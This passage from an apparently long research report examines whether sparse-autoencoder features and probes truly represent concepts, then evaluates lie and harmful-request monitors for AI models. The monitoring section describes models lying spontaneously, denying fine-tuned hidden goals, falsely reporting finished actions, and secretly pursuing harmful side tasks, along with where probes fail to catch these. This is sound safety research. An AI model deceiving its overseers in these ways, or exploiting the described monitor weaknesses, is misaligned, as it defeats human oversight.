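2. On those inputs, a feature that responds to the other property is as consistent as one that responds to the concept.
3. A feature that responds to the other property does not represent the concept.

If all three are true, a consistent response on the test inputs is not enough. The first is trivially true, since "being one of the harmful requests in this test" is such a property, but it matters only if the model could plausibly track the other property. In a test for truth, the model could plausibly track scientific acceptance instead. A feature for scientific acceptance would also pass the test, because researchers can confidently label only well-settled statements, not ones such as Herrmann and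 Levinstein's "humans have free will".

A defender of the criterion can reply that the tests were too narrow and that a feature must respond consistently on every possible input. This requirement would rule out most correlates. It would distinguish truth from scientific acceptance, for example, because scientists are sometimes wrong. But no experiment can establish consistency on every possible input, and even that wouldn't distinguish properties that always occur together. A triangle with three equal sides always has three equal angles, so no input could show which of the two a feature represents.

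*Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation in several fields, describes a similar ambiguity in the brain. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. They carry information about both that pattern and the edges that produce it, so information alone does not determine which one they represent. Nor does information alone show when a representation is wrong. Someone who puts on prism glasses may at first reach to the left for an object on the right, but their internal state carries as much information about the object as anyone else's. Similarly, a probe with an AUROC of 0 separates true from false as completely as one with an AUROC of 1.

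### Labels for networks with random weights

SAEs trained on networks that have learned nothing also yield features with plausible labels. If a consistent response were enough for a feature to represent a concept, these networks would represent concepts, which seems absurd.

Thomas Heap and colleagues provide the evidence in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on five versions of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

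- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each original weight matrix;
- the same, but with the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the model's input;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random embedding every time a token occurred, so that two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

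The SAEs had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, and 32 fired on each token. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to predict whether the feature fired on highlighted tokens in a passage. In the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control was close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

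The random networks' features mostly responded to particular tokens. One fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another fired on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve structure already present in the text. Suppose an activation is $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ records which few properties are present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

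$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

An SAE may still recover $\mathbf{z}$, because only the directions have changed. Real layers are not simple multiplications, but in a small test the structure also survived a random network with a nonlinear step.

A defender of consistency can reasonably accept that the "Stark" feature represents the token "Stark". The label was wrong because it described nouns for people or entities with authority over something, and a test on texts about authority that don't contain "Stark" would have shown this. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against lenient label scores than against consistency. The researchers also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features of the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas features of the trained network fired on a wider variety of tokens in later layers, and some of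 these still had labels that scored well. The researchers do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

This reply keeps the link between a consistent response and a correct label, but it leaves out what the feature does for the network. A network with random weights predicts the next token very badly, so its "Stark" feature can't help explain any success at prediction. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without representing it. On this view, a state represents something only if later processing is sensitive to what the state is about.

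### Concepts without a consistent feature

The argument against necessity can be stated in two premises:

1. A model can carry information about a concept, and use it, without having any single feature that responds to all cases of the concept and nothing else.
2. A model that does this represents the concept.

A model can therefore represent a concept without a consistent feature. The first premise is plausible because a concept can be spread over several features, as when an "algebra" feature activates in place of a "math" feature on some inputs, and because the way the model encodes a concept can change with the context, as the factuality direction did in the chakras conversation.

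Suppose a concept is spread out, so that a "math" feature never fires on algebra. A defender of the consistency test can argue that this feature represents only the rest of mathematics, while the model represents the whole subject through a group of features or through a direction that only a probe would find. Consistency could then still be necessary for a single feature to represent a concept, but the absence of a consistent SAE feature would not show that the model lacks the concept.

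When the way a model encodes a concept changes with context, a defender of the consistency criterion can apply it to the decoding rule instead of the direction. In the earlier invented example, true answers lay at (4, 1) and false ones at (4, −1) in ordinary chats, while in role-play true answers lay at (−4, −1) and false ones at (−4, 1). No single direction separates true from false across both contexts, but a rule based on the product of the two numbers is perfectly consistent, because the product is positive for every true answer and negative for every false one.

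A complicated enough decoding rule could be consistent whatever the model represents. For example, a second language model might reconstruct the sentence from the activations and then judge its truth by itself. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore counts only probes that are plausible stand-ins for how the rest of the model decodes the activation. If the later layers were linear, the probe should be linear too, and it should be as simple as its accuracy allows. Harding does not specify exactly which probes qualify. If probes are limited in some such way, the argument against necessity works against criteria that require a single direction, but not against criteria that allow any decoding the model itself could perform.

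### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding proposes three requirements for saying that a model's activations represent a property. In one example, she imagines that BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if BERT represents parts of speech.

The first requirement is information: the activations must carry information about the property. If $Z$ is the property and $\mathbf{x}$ the activation, a probe with average prediction error $L$ (its cross-entropy loss) guarantees that

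$$I(Z;\mathbf{x}) = H(Z)-H(Z\mid\mathbf{x}) \ge H(Z)-L$$

where $I$ is the information they share and $H$ measures uncertainty. If nouns and verbs are equally common, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the part of speech. A failed probe proves nothing, because a better one might exist.

The second requirement is use, which means the model relies on this information to perform its task. Harding's test is to change the activation so that every suitable probe becomes less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions. If the model then performs its task worse, it was using the information.

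An experiment that changes one property must keep the others fixed. Given "The man with the children [MASK] at us", BERT should assign "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If removing information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, BERT seems to have been using that information. But if the change also scrambled information about which noun is the subject, that could explain the result instead. Harding accepts that real experiments can only approximate these conditions.

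The third requirement is that misrepresentation is possible. In the waltzes example, the activation would carry information that later layers process as "verb". Changing the activation so that suitable probes classify the word as a noun, with everything else fixed, should correct BERT's judgement of the sentence. Such misrepresentation differs from having no representation of parts of speech.

A feature can represent a concept and still occasionally fire when the concept is absent, which is a problem for any test that demands perfect consistency. Suppose a "harmful request" feature fires on a harmless chemistry question. If a feature represented only the exact set of inputs on which it fires, this would not be an error, because the feature would represent "harmful request or question like this one", and no feature could ever be wrong. Under Harding's test, if removing the signal of harm makes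 the model answer the chemistry question properly, there is reason to say that the feature misrepresented the question. Such errors may even help to show what the feature represents.

Philosophers disagree about whether the third requirement, the possibility of misrepresentation, is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical information condition but omits misrepresentation on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure by themselves. Harding describes the three requirements as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

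### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask the narrower question of when an internal signal for truth should count as a belief. They propose four requirements, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model should know the answer | "Paris is the capital of France" comes out as true |
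| Coherence | The decoded beliefs respect logic and don't depend on wording | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same verdict |
| Uniformity | The same decoding method works across subjects | A method that works for the locations of cities also works for the sizes of numbers |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to choose its output | When researchers mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model recommends a newspaper for the rain |

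Coherence is consistency across wordings and logical combinations, and uniformity is consistency across domains. Neither is enough for a feature to represent a concept. A feature that tracks "believed by most Westerners" would come close to satisfying coherence, because people who believe a statement usually reject its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement corresponds to Harding's information requirement, and their accounts of use are similar. Herrmann and Levinstein consider a misrepresentation requirement redundant here, because anything that can mark a statement as true can also mark a false statement as true.

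Uniformity is the requirement closest to consistency, and they treat it as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a single direction at one layer would indicate truth for every sentence. At the other, no direction would indicate truth even within a narrow subject. They expect real models to fall somewhere in between, and the more uniform a representation is, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

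Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity for a pragmatic reason. A model might track truth in a different way for every subject, and it would then have beliefs in some sense. But researchers could not read those beliefs if they did not know where to look for each new sentence, so Herrmann and Levinstein see little use in saying that the model has a representation of truth.

The uniformity of a representation also depends on the methods available for reading it. Marks and Tegmark found that probes work better at later layers when statements combine several claims. A researcher who always reads the same layer might therefore find little uniformity, while one with a theory of which layer to read for each kind of sentence could find a lot in the same model. The method must still work across domains, so the requirement is no weaker. A direction whose sign flips with the subject is not uniform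 under a fixed linear probe, but it might be under a method that can predict the flips.

One objection to Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement is that a model could gain a belief merely because researchers invented a better probe. They can reasonably answer that they are asking when it is fruitful to attribute beliefs, which depends partly on the interpreter. But then a lack of uniformity can show at most that a representation is of little use to researchers with today's methods, not that the model doesn't keep track of truth.

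They are more cautious about stability over time. People's beliefs mostly persist from day to day and change in predictable ways when they learn something. In the standard Bayesian account, someone who learns $E$ moves from the degrees of belief $P_0$ to

$$P_1(\cdot)=P_0(\cdot\mid E)$$

A language model's beliefs could change during training or within a conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require beliefs to stay stable while training changes the weights. Within a conversation, they think it may be reasonable to require that new information not usually overturn certain beliefs. But they leave the matter open, because philosophers disagree more about how beliefs should change over time than about what beliefs should be like at a single moment, and because methods for measuring such changes in models were undeveloped.

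A belief may change when the evidence changes, so an unstable score does not by itself show that a direction fails to represent a belief. But in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, the factuality margin kept reversing while two speakers merely repeated their positions, whereas a belief that followed the Bayesian rule should have settled.

### How interventions test use

It is fairly easy to test whether a model uses a feature that represents grammatical number. After "People", the model should predict "are" rather than "is", and changing the representation from plural to singular should reverse that preference. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that this test is harder for truth, because what a model does with a belief depends on what else it is doing. Accurate beliefs would help it both to inform and to deceive, but the outputs would be different. A truth direction may therefore help produce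 a model's answers even if it doesn't make them more truthful.

One common intervention is patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Researchers might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", store a layer's activation and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that activation can determine the answer. To patch only a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 from run A into run B, they use

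$$\mathbf{x}_B^{\text{patched}}=\mathbf{x}_B+(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_A-\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

A successful patch looks like proof of use, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how it can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden numbers:

$$\mathbf{h}=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

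The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves out the third number. Patching along it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input itself had been changed to 5. The value along this direction varies with the input because the direction includes the first number, and patching it affects the output because the direction includes the second. The patch connects the two through a pathway that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs.

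Makelov and colleagues found what they consider a real case in GPT-2 Small. The prompt names Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the model should answer "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that the model relies partly on a signal about which name came first. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction carrying this signal in the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP and in the residual stream. The MLP is a block that processes each token separately, and the earlier researchers considered this one unimportant for the task. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

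On average, GPT-2 favours the right name by about 33 to 1. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logarithm of these odds. A reduction of more than 100 percent means the model favoured the wrong name on average after the patch.

| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
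| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the following weights cancel out, so it cannot affect the output by itself. Yet removing it eliminated most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer instead of weakening it. We would expect both results if the single-direction patch had activated a dormant pathway. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, so it is a much better candidate for the signal GPT-2 uses.

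Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who invented the search method, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that such cases are a normal part of network geometry, because activations naturally vary along directions that later weights cancel out, and that there is no reason to expect a faithful representation to avoid those directions.

They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good explanations. In the three-number network, the third number clearly carries the signal. Removing the disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), from its direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with only this remainder from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third number would also count as illusory under the test.

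This calculation depends on the remainder's length. The patching formula requires rescaling the remainder to length 1, which makes the output 5, so the third number passes. But the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves a remainder along the same line, so it also passes. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two directions in this network, though not for the reason they suggest in their figure. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the two directions' roles. They argue that in GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

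The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 result differently. Wu and colleagues regard changing 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, since they often see figures around 85 percent in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

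Much of the dispute is about the word "illusion". Both sides accept that a patch can give a direction an effect it does not have in ordinary runs, and Wu and colleagues would find well-supported cases interesting as evidence of hidden causal structure. But the difference between patched and ordinary runs is crucial for deciding whether a model uses a feature, because a successful patch shows only that the direction can affect the output. The comparison with the whole MLP gives good reason to doubt that this direction normally does, although Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP may instead contain two signals that usually cancel out.

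Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAE features could change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. An ordinary SAE scored 0.72, one whose directions had to stay near random starting values scored 0.73, and those with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. Training the directions improved on fixed random ones, but directions kept near random values did about as well as ordinary ones, so success at editing a fact is weak evidence that an SAE found the features the model uses.

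### Whether a feature has its meaning alone

All these tests examine a feature's own inputs and effects. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers whether a feature's meaning could depend on the rest of the system. Holism about meaning is the view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words, while atomism is the view that each unit has its meaning independently. Grindrod notes that a list of SAE features with separate labels suggests atomism.

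On a third view, features are the basic parts of word meanings, so that "king" might consist of "masculine", "royal" and "leader". An SAE rebuilds activations by adding features together, which seems to support this view. Grindrod compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, and combining them could rebuild many words, but the columns would not be parts of the words' meanings.

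Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to show that an SAE can account for most of the variance in activations while missing most of the directions that produced them. They built activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the best recovered 43 percent.

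Real features don't look much like basic meanings either. Grindrod examines the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, chosen because only four features contributed noticeably. One responded to forms of "grow", one to the ending "-ing", one apparently to first-person contexts and one to verbs involving the body. The first supplied most of the word's meaning by itself. Larger SAEs make the problem worse, because they have millions of features, which is more than the number of words the features are supposed to explain.

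Grindrod therefore places features alongside words in a network whose connections represent similarity of meaning. Two models could give a word different coordinates but the same meaning if its nearest neighbours were the same in both. This describes how language models seem to handle meaning, and he does not claim that it must be true of language in general.

If holism about meaning is right, two features that fire on the same test inputs could still differ in meaning because they have different neighbours. A defender of consistency can reply that a feature's neighbours also depend on how features respond to text, so holism is a reason to test more features together, not to abandon the criterion. Researchers can also measure a detector's precision and sensitivity without a complete theory of meaning or knowledge of its neighbours.

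The network view also has a difficulty. Between any two directions there is always a third, so a continuous space could contain infinitely many features, too many for a network of separate nodes. Grindrod answers that most of these would mean nothing. For example, we have no reason to expect a meaningful feature between those for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall. That is plausible for people, but less so for colours, which Bhalla and colleagues found along a continuous shape in Llama, because a direction between two hues may represent another hue.

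## What consistency to require of a safety monitor

A monitor for lies should flag lies and rarely flag honest answers, including in situations its designers never tried. Unlike an explanation of the lies, it doesn't have to pass tests of whether the model uses the feature it detects. The hard part is predicting how the monitor will do on unfamiliar cases. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a good test score is often a poor guide to this.

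### Lies that nobody asked for

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to detect deceptive replies in DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. In each conversation, the developer's instructions contain a sensitive fact, such as that a museum's prized vase is probably counterfeit, and the reply either discloses or hides it. The probes had excellent AUROCs on replies that the models wrote themselves.

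The researchers prompted most of the deceptive replies by adding an instruction to deceive. A few were spontaneous, and the probes hardly detected those.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies in the test | 2,979 | 2,928 |
| Spontaneous ones among them | 271 | 122 |
| AUROC, all deceptive replies | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Paired AUROC, spontaneous only | 0.54–0.61 | 0.53–0.72 |
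| Spontaneous ones flagged | 9% | 2% |

The paired AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a deceptive reply above an honest reply to the same prompt. For prompted deception, it was between 0.90 and 1.00 across two probes, one fitted on the model's own replies and one on replies written in advance.

The headline figures could hardly have revealed the problem. If the same honest replies serve as the comparison for both kinds of lie, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

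$$A_{\text{pooled}} = p\,A_{\text{spontaneous}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{prompted}}$$

where $p$ is the share of lies that are spontaneous. For the 70B model, $p$ is 122/2,928, or about 0.04. A probe that ranked every prompted lie perfectly and guessed at random on spontaneous ones would therefore have a pooled AUROC of 0.98, the same as the real one.

Detection rates hide failures in the same way. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of 900 prompted lies and 5 percent of 100 spontaneous ones. It catches 855 + 5 = 860 of the 1,000 lies, or 86 percent. If 900 of the lies in actual use were spontaneous and 100 were prompted, the same monitor would catch only 14 percent.

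Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies it missed were subtle. Many misled by omission or euphemism, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest reply did. In one case the two replies described a security failure in nearly the same words, and their scores differed by at most 0.01. Some of the misses may therefore be due more to the labels than to the detector.

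Spontaneous deception seems detectable in principle. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), a probe fitted on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.98 on other examples from the same setting when it read the model's response. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe reached only 0.60. So a monitor may need to be fitted on examples of spontaneous deception and to read the model's response rather than just the prompt.

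Prompted lies remain popular in tests because they are easy to produce. In February 2026, about 25 researchers at a workshop held by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, gave simple transcripts of instructed deception a low rating as a test for detectors. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, the group thought such transcripts were too easy or too unlike realistic deception to be informative.

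Unfamiliar data can also cause false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a probe for the 8B model on MASK, a dataset of 1,000 situations that pressure a model to lie, and applied it to DolusChat. With the threshold set to catch 99 percent of lies, the probe flagged roughly half of the honest replies. A probe fitted on DolusChat flagged only 10.3 percent of them, even with the threshold low enough to catch every lie.

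### High AUROC, few alarms

A monitor can be very good at ranking lies above honest answers and still catch few lies at a usable threshold. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that gives AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or cleaning up an inbox, while something in the task puts pressure on them. A language model then checks what each agent told the user against the record of what the agent did. In one run, an agent reported that it had deleted all the relevant emails when it had deleted nothing.

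The researchers fitted a probe for false claims of this kind and tested it on 332 runs by Gemini models. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. Its detection rate depended heavily on how many false alarms they allowed.

| False-positive rate per turn | Deceptive runs caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 9–34% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 41–71% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 91–100% |

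The intervals, calculated here from the counts, are wide because there were only 37 deceptive runs. The probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed Gemini's transcripts. A probe on Gemini's own activations may give different results.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no lies under a strict limit on false positives, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold, most of which nobody would use. Suppose a test has 300 honest texts, and four of them score higher than every lie, while the other 296 score lower than every lie. The AUROC is 296/300, or 0.987. But a 1 percent limit on false positives allows only three false alarms, so the threshold has to be above at least one of those four texts, and the monitor catches no lies.

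Something similar happened with *Liars' Bench*, a collection of about 73,000 lies and honest answers from four models. One of its seven datasets consists mostly of replies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it did know. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer usually scored the lies above the honest replies, but it flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions.

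Setting the threshold separately for each dataset helped, but not enough. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1 percent of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model.

Many evaluations don't report such figures. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure and leaves strict false-positive limits to future work, explaining that it studies how models represent lies rather than a detector ready for use. That choice is reasonable, but a developer can't get a detection rate at such a limit from its results.

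### Role-play and reversed correlates

Properties that correlate with truth can also inflate a probe's score, and the role-play study by von Klinski and colleagues shows how to check for them. They had three language models answer questions both as ordinary assistants and in 15 roles with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. People and a language model checked the 8,916 answers. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its ordinary role, even if the character would believe it.

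In the basic test, every honest answer follows an ordinary system prompt and every false one follows a role-play prompt. A probe could therefore succeed just by recognizing the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers also placed honest and false answers after the same role-play prompt.

Three further tests each reverse something that usually correlates with truth. In one, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer the more likely continuation. In another, a character privately holds the false belief but has no instruction to state it. In the third, the wrong answer follows the formatting instruction and the correct one breaks it. The model has to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

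The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | Likelihood reversed | Character's belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
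| DolusChat | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' new training data | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The four earlier probes in the table do almost equally well on the basic test. With the same role-play prompt, two of them do worse than guessing, and all four fail when compliance is reversed. Each of the eight earlier probes in the study fails at least one of the three reversal tests.

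The new probe is linear, like the others, and differs mainly in its training examples. These include questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so that compliance and likelihood no longer correlate with truth. Its perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising, as the researchers say, because they designed the training data with these correlates in mind. Its 0.98 under role-play is better evidence, since the probe was not trained on role-play.

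A probe can pass all three reversal tests and still fail elsewhere. For Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" was almost perfect on them, but its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt. Some other correlate must have driven its scores. The study also covers only single replies, not characters that emerge over a long conversation.

### More varied training data

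The most hopeful results come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of situations, including ordinary chats, deception games and misreported tool results. They labelled a transcript as a lie if the final reply contradicted something established earlier. They then trained probes on the activations of nine large models and tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a harmful side task.

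In one such test, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. When false alarms were limited to 1 percent of harmless steps, the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the language-model monitor Kimi K3, at a small fraction of the cost. Detection kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000, with no sign of levelling off.

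These figures are a little optimistic for practical use. The researchers set each threshold on the test data, whereas a developer has to choose it beforehand. The probes also read the model's activations after a follow-up question. For the second set of agent tests, the researchers chose a more specific question because a vaguer one caused false alarms in long runs. They acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge in realistic use.

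The probes also worked in cases where the text alone can't reveal a lie. Researchers fine-tuned eight versions of a model to pursue a hidden goal and deny it when asked. The same denial is a lie from a model with that goal and honest from one without it. The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for a model meant to underperform at mathematics. The researchers present evidence that this last model may not have believed it had the goal.

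Seven of these models came from *Did you lie?* by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), whose own probes had dropped sharply in performance on models of this kind. They concluded that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. The FIBS results weaken the evidence for that conclusion but do not overturn it, since three of the eight AUROCs were still well below 0.9.

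For one of the eight models, the probe's performance depended on the type of user. The researchers trained this model to steer customers towards a fictional company, but only if the system prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer. When an enterprise customer asked about the goal, the probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials at a 2 percent false-positive rate, but it caught only 2 percent when a free-tier user asked. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different character for free users, one that may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag that character's denials as lies, but an auditor who tested only the free tier would have missed the goal.

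### Probes in production

Developers who monitor real traffic constantly deal with mixtures of cases like these. In their work for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues tested probes for cyber-attack requests on nine datasets that differed in prompt length, number of turns and resemblance to legitimate security work. Long prompts were often close to a million tokens. The table gives the error rates of four kinds of probe and of a language model that reads the whole text.

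| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long texts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe (learns which tokens to weight) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
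| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

A linear probe with an overall error of only 6.2 percent missed nearly every attack in one domain. The overall figure gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and false alarms affect many users. That weighting is sensible for choosing a threshold, but it makes the overall error a poor guide to where a monitor fails.

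The windowed probe fixed most of this problem through better design, without training on long texts. Training an attention probe directly on long texts worked as well, but it cost 22 times as much. No detector was best in every domain, and Kramár and colleagues say all their detectors remain far from robust against determined attackers.

Anthropic's limit on false alarms is much stricter than those in most research papers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, down from 0.38 percent for an earlier version. That is 500 flags per million exchanges,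 whereas a 1 percent false-positive rate would produce about 10,000.

Real traffic shows how often a monitor raises an alarm, but not how often it misses a harmful exchange, because nobody has labelled the exchanges it let through. Cunningham and colleagues therefore relied on people who spent over 1,700 hours trying to get past the system. No one found a single method that got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is good evidence that the whole system is hard to get past, but it doesn't provide a miss rate for the probe.

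### A proposed standard

The standard below is this report's own proposal. It draws on the studies above, but none of them contains it, and its numerical limits are matters of judgement.

A monitor should come with a written definition of what it detects and a list of the domains it covers. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a monitor that raises no alarm has failed. The FIBS probes are meant to detect statements that the model believes to be false, not misleading omissions, so several of the lies that the DolusChat probes missed might fall outside their scope. Definitions that refer to motives are harder to apply. Something can be deceptive in some sense without having a strategy, as a stick insect is, and Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that labelling a reply as strategic deception requires knowing how the model would have behaved in other situations.

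Developers should then fix one threshold, using data that plays no further part in the test. They also need to fix everything else that affects the score, including the layer, the tokens, any follow-up question and the rule for combining token scores. Small choices can matter a great deal. *Did you lie?* could reproduce the reported performance of an earlier deception probe only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the published code. The code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, while its accompanying paper described using the average score of each text. *Did you lie?* also cites a warning that changing the layer alone can greatly change the share of lies caught.

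With the threshold $\tau$ fixed, the main requirement applies to the worst domain instead of the average. If $D$ is the set of domains, $s$ the lowest acceptable sensitivity and $\alpha$ the highest acceptable false-positive rate, the monitor passes if

$$\min_{d\in D}\ \text{sensitivity}_d(\tau)\ \ge\ s \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{d\in D}\ \text{FPR}_d(\tau)\ \le\ \alpha$$

The monitor in the invented example, which catches 86 percent of lies overall, would have a sensitivity of 5 percent by this rule. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe would have a sensitivity of less than 1 percent.

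Both rates should refer to the same unit, preferably a whole conversation, so that developers don't have to infer how many honest conversations trigger an alarm. *AgentDecept* measures detection per run but false alarms per turn, and its runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2 percent per turn would mean that 28 percent of honest runs had at least one. The real share must have been about 5 percent or less, because every honest run with an alarm outscores all the deceptive runs that the probe missed, and a larger share would have made an AUROC of 0.979 impossible.

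### How many tests are enough

A perfect result on a small test allows for a surprisingly high miss rate. If a monitor misses a share $m$ of cases, the chance that it misses none of $n$ independent ones is $(1-m)^n$. The largest miss rate that remains plausible at the 95 percent level is the one for which this chance is 5 percent:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

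With no misses in 300 tests, $m$ is about 1 percent. With no misses in 30, it is about 10 percent.

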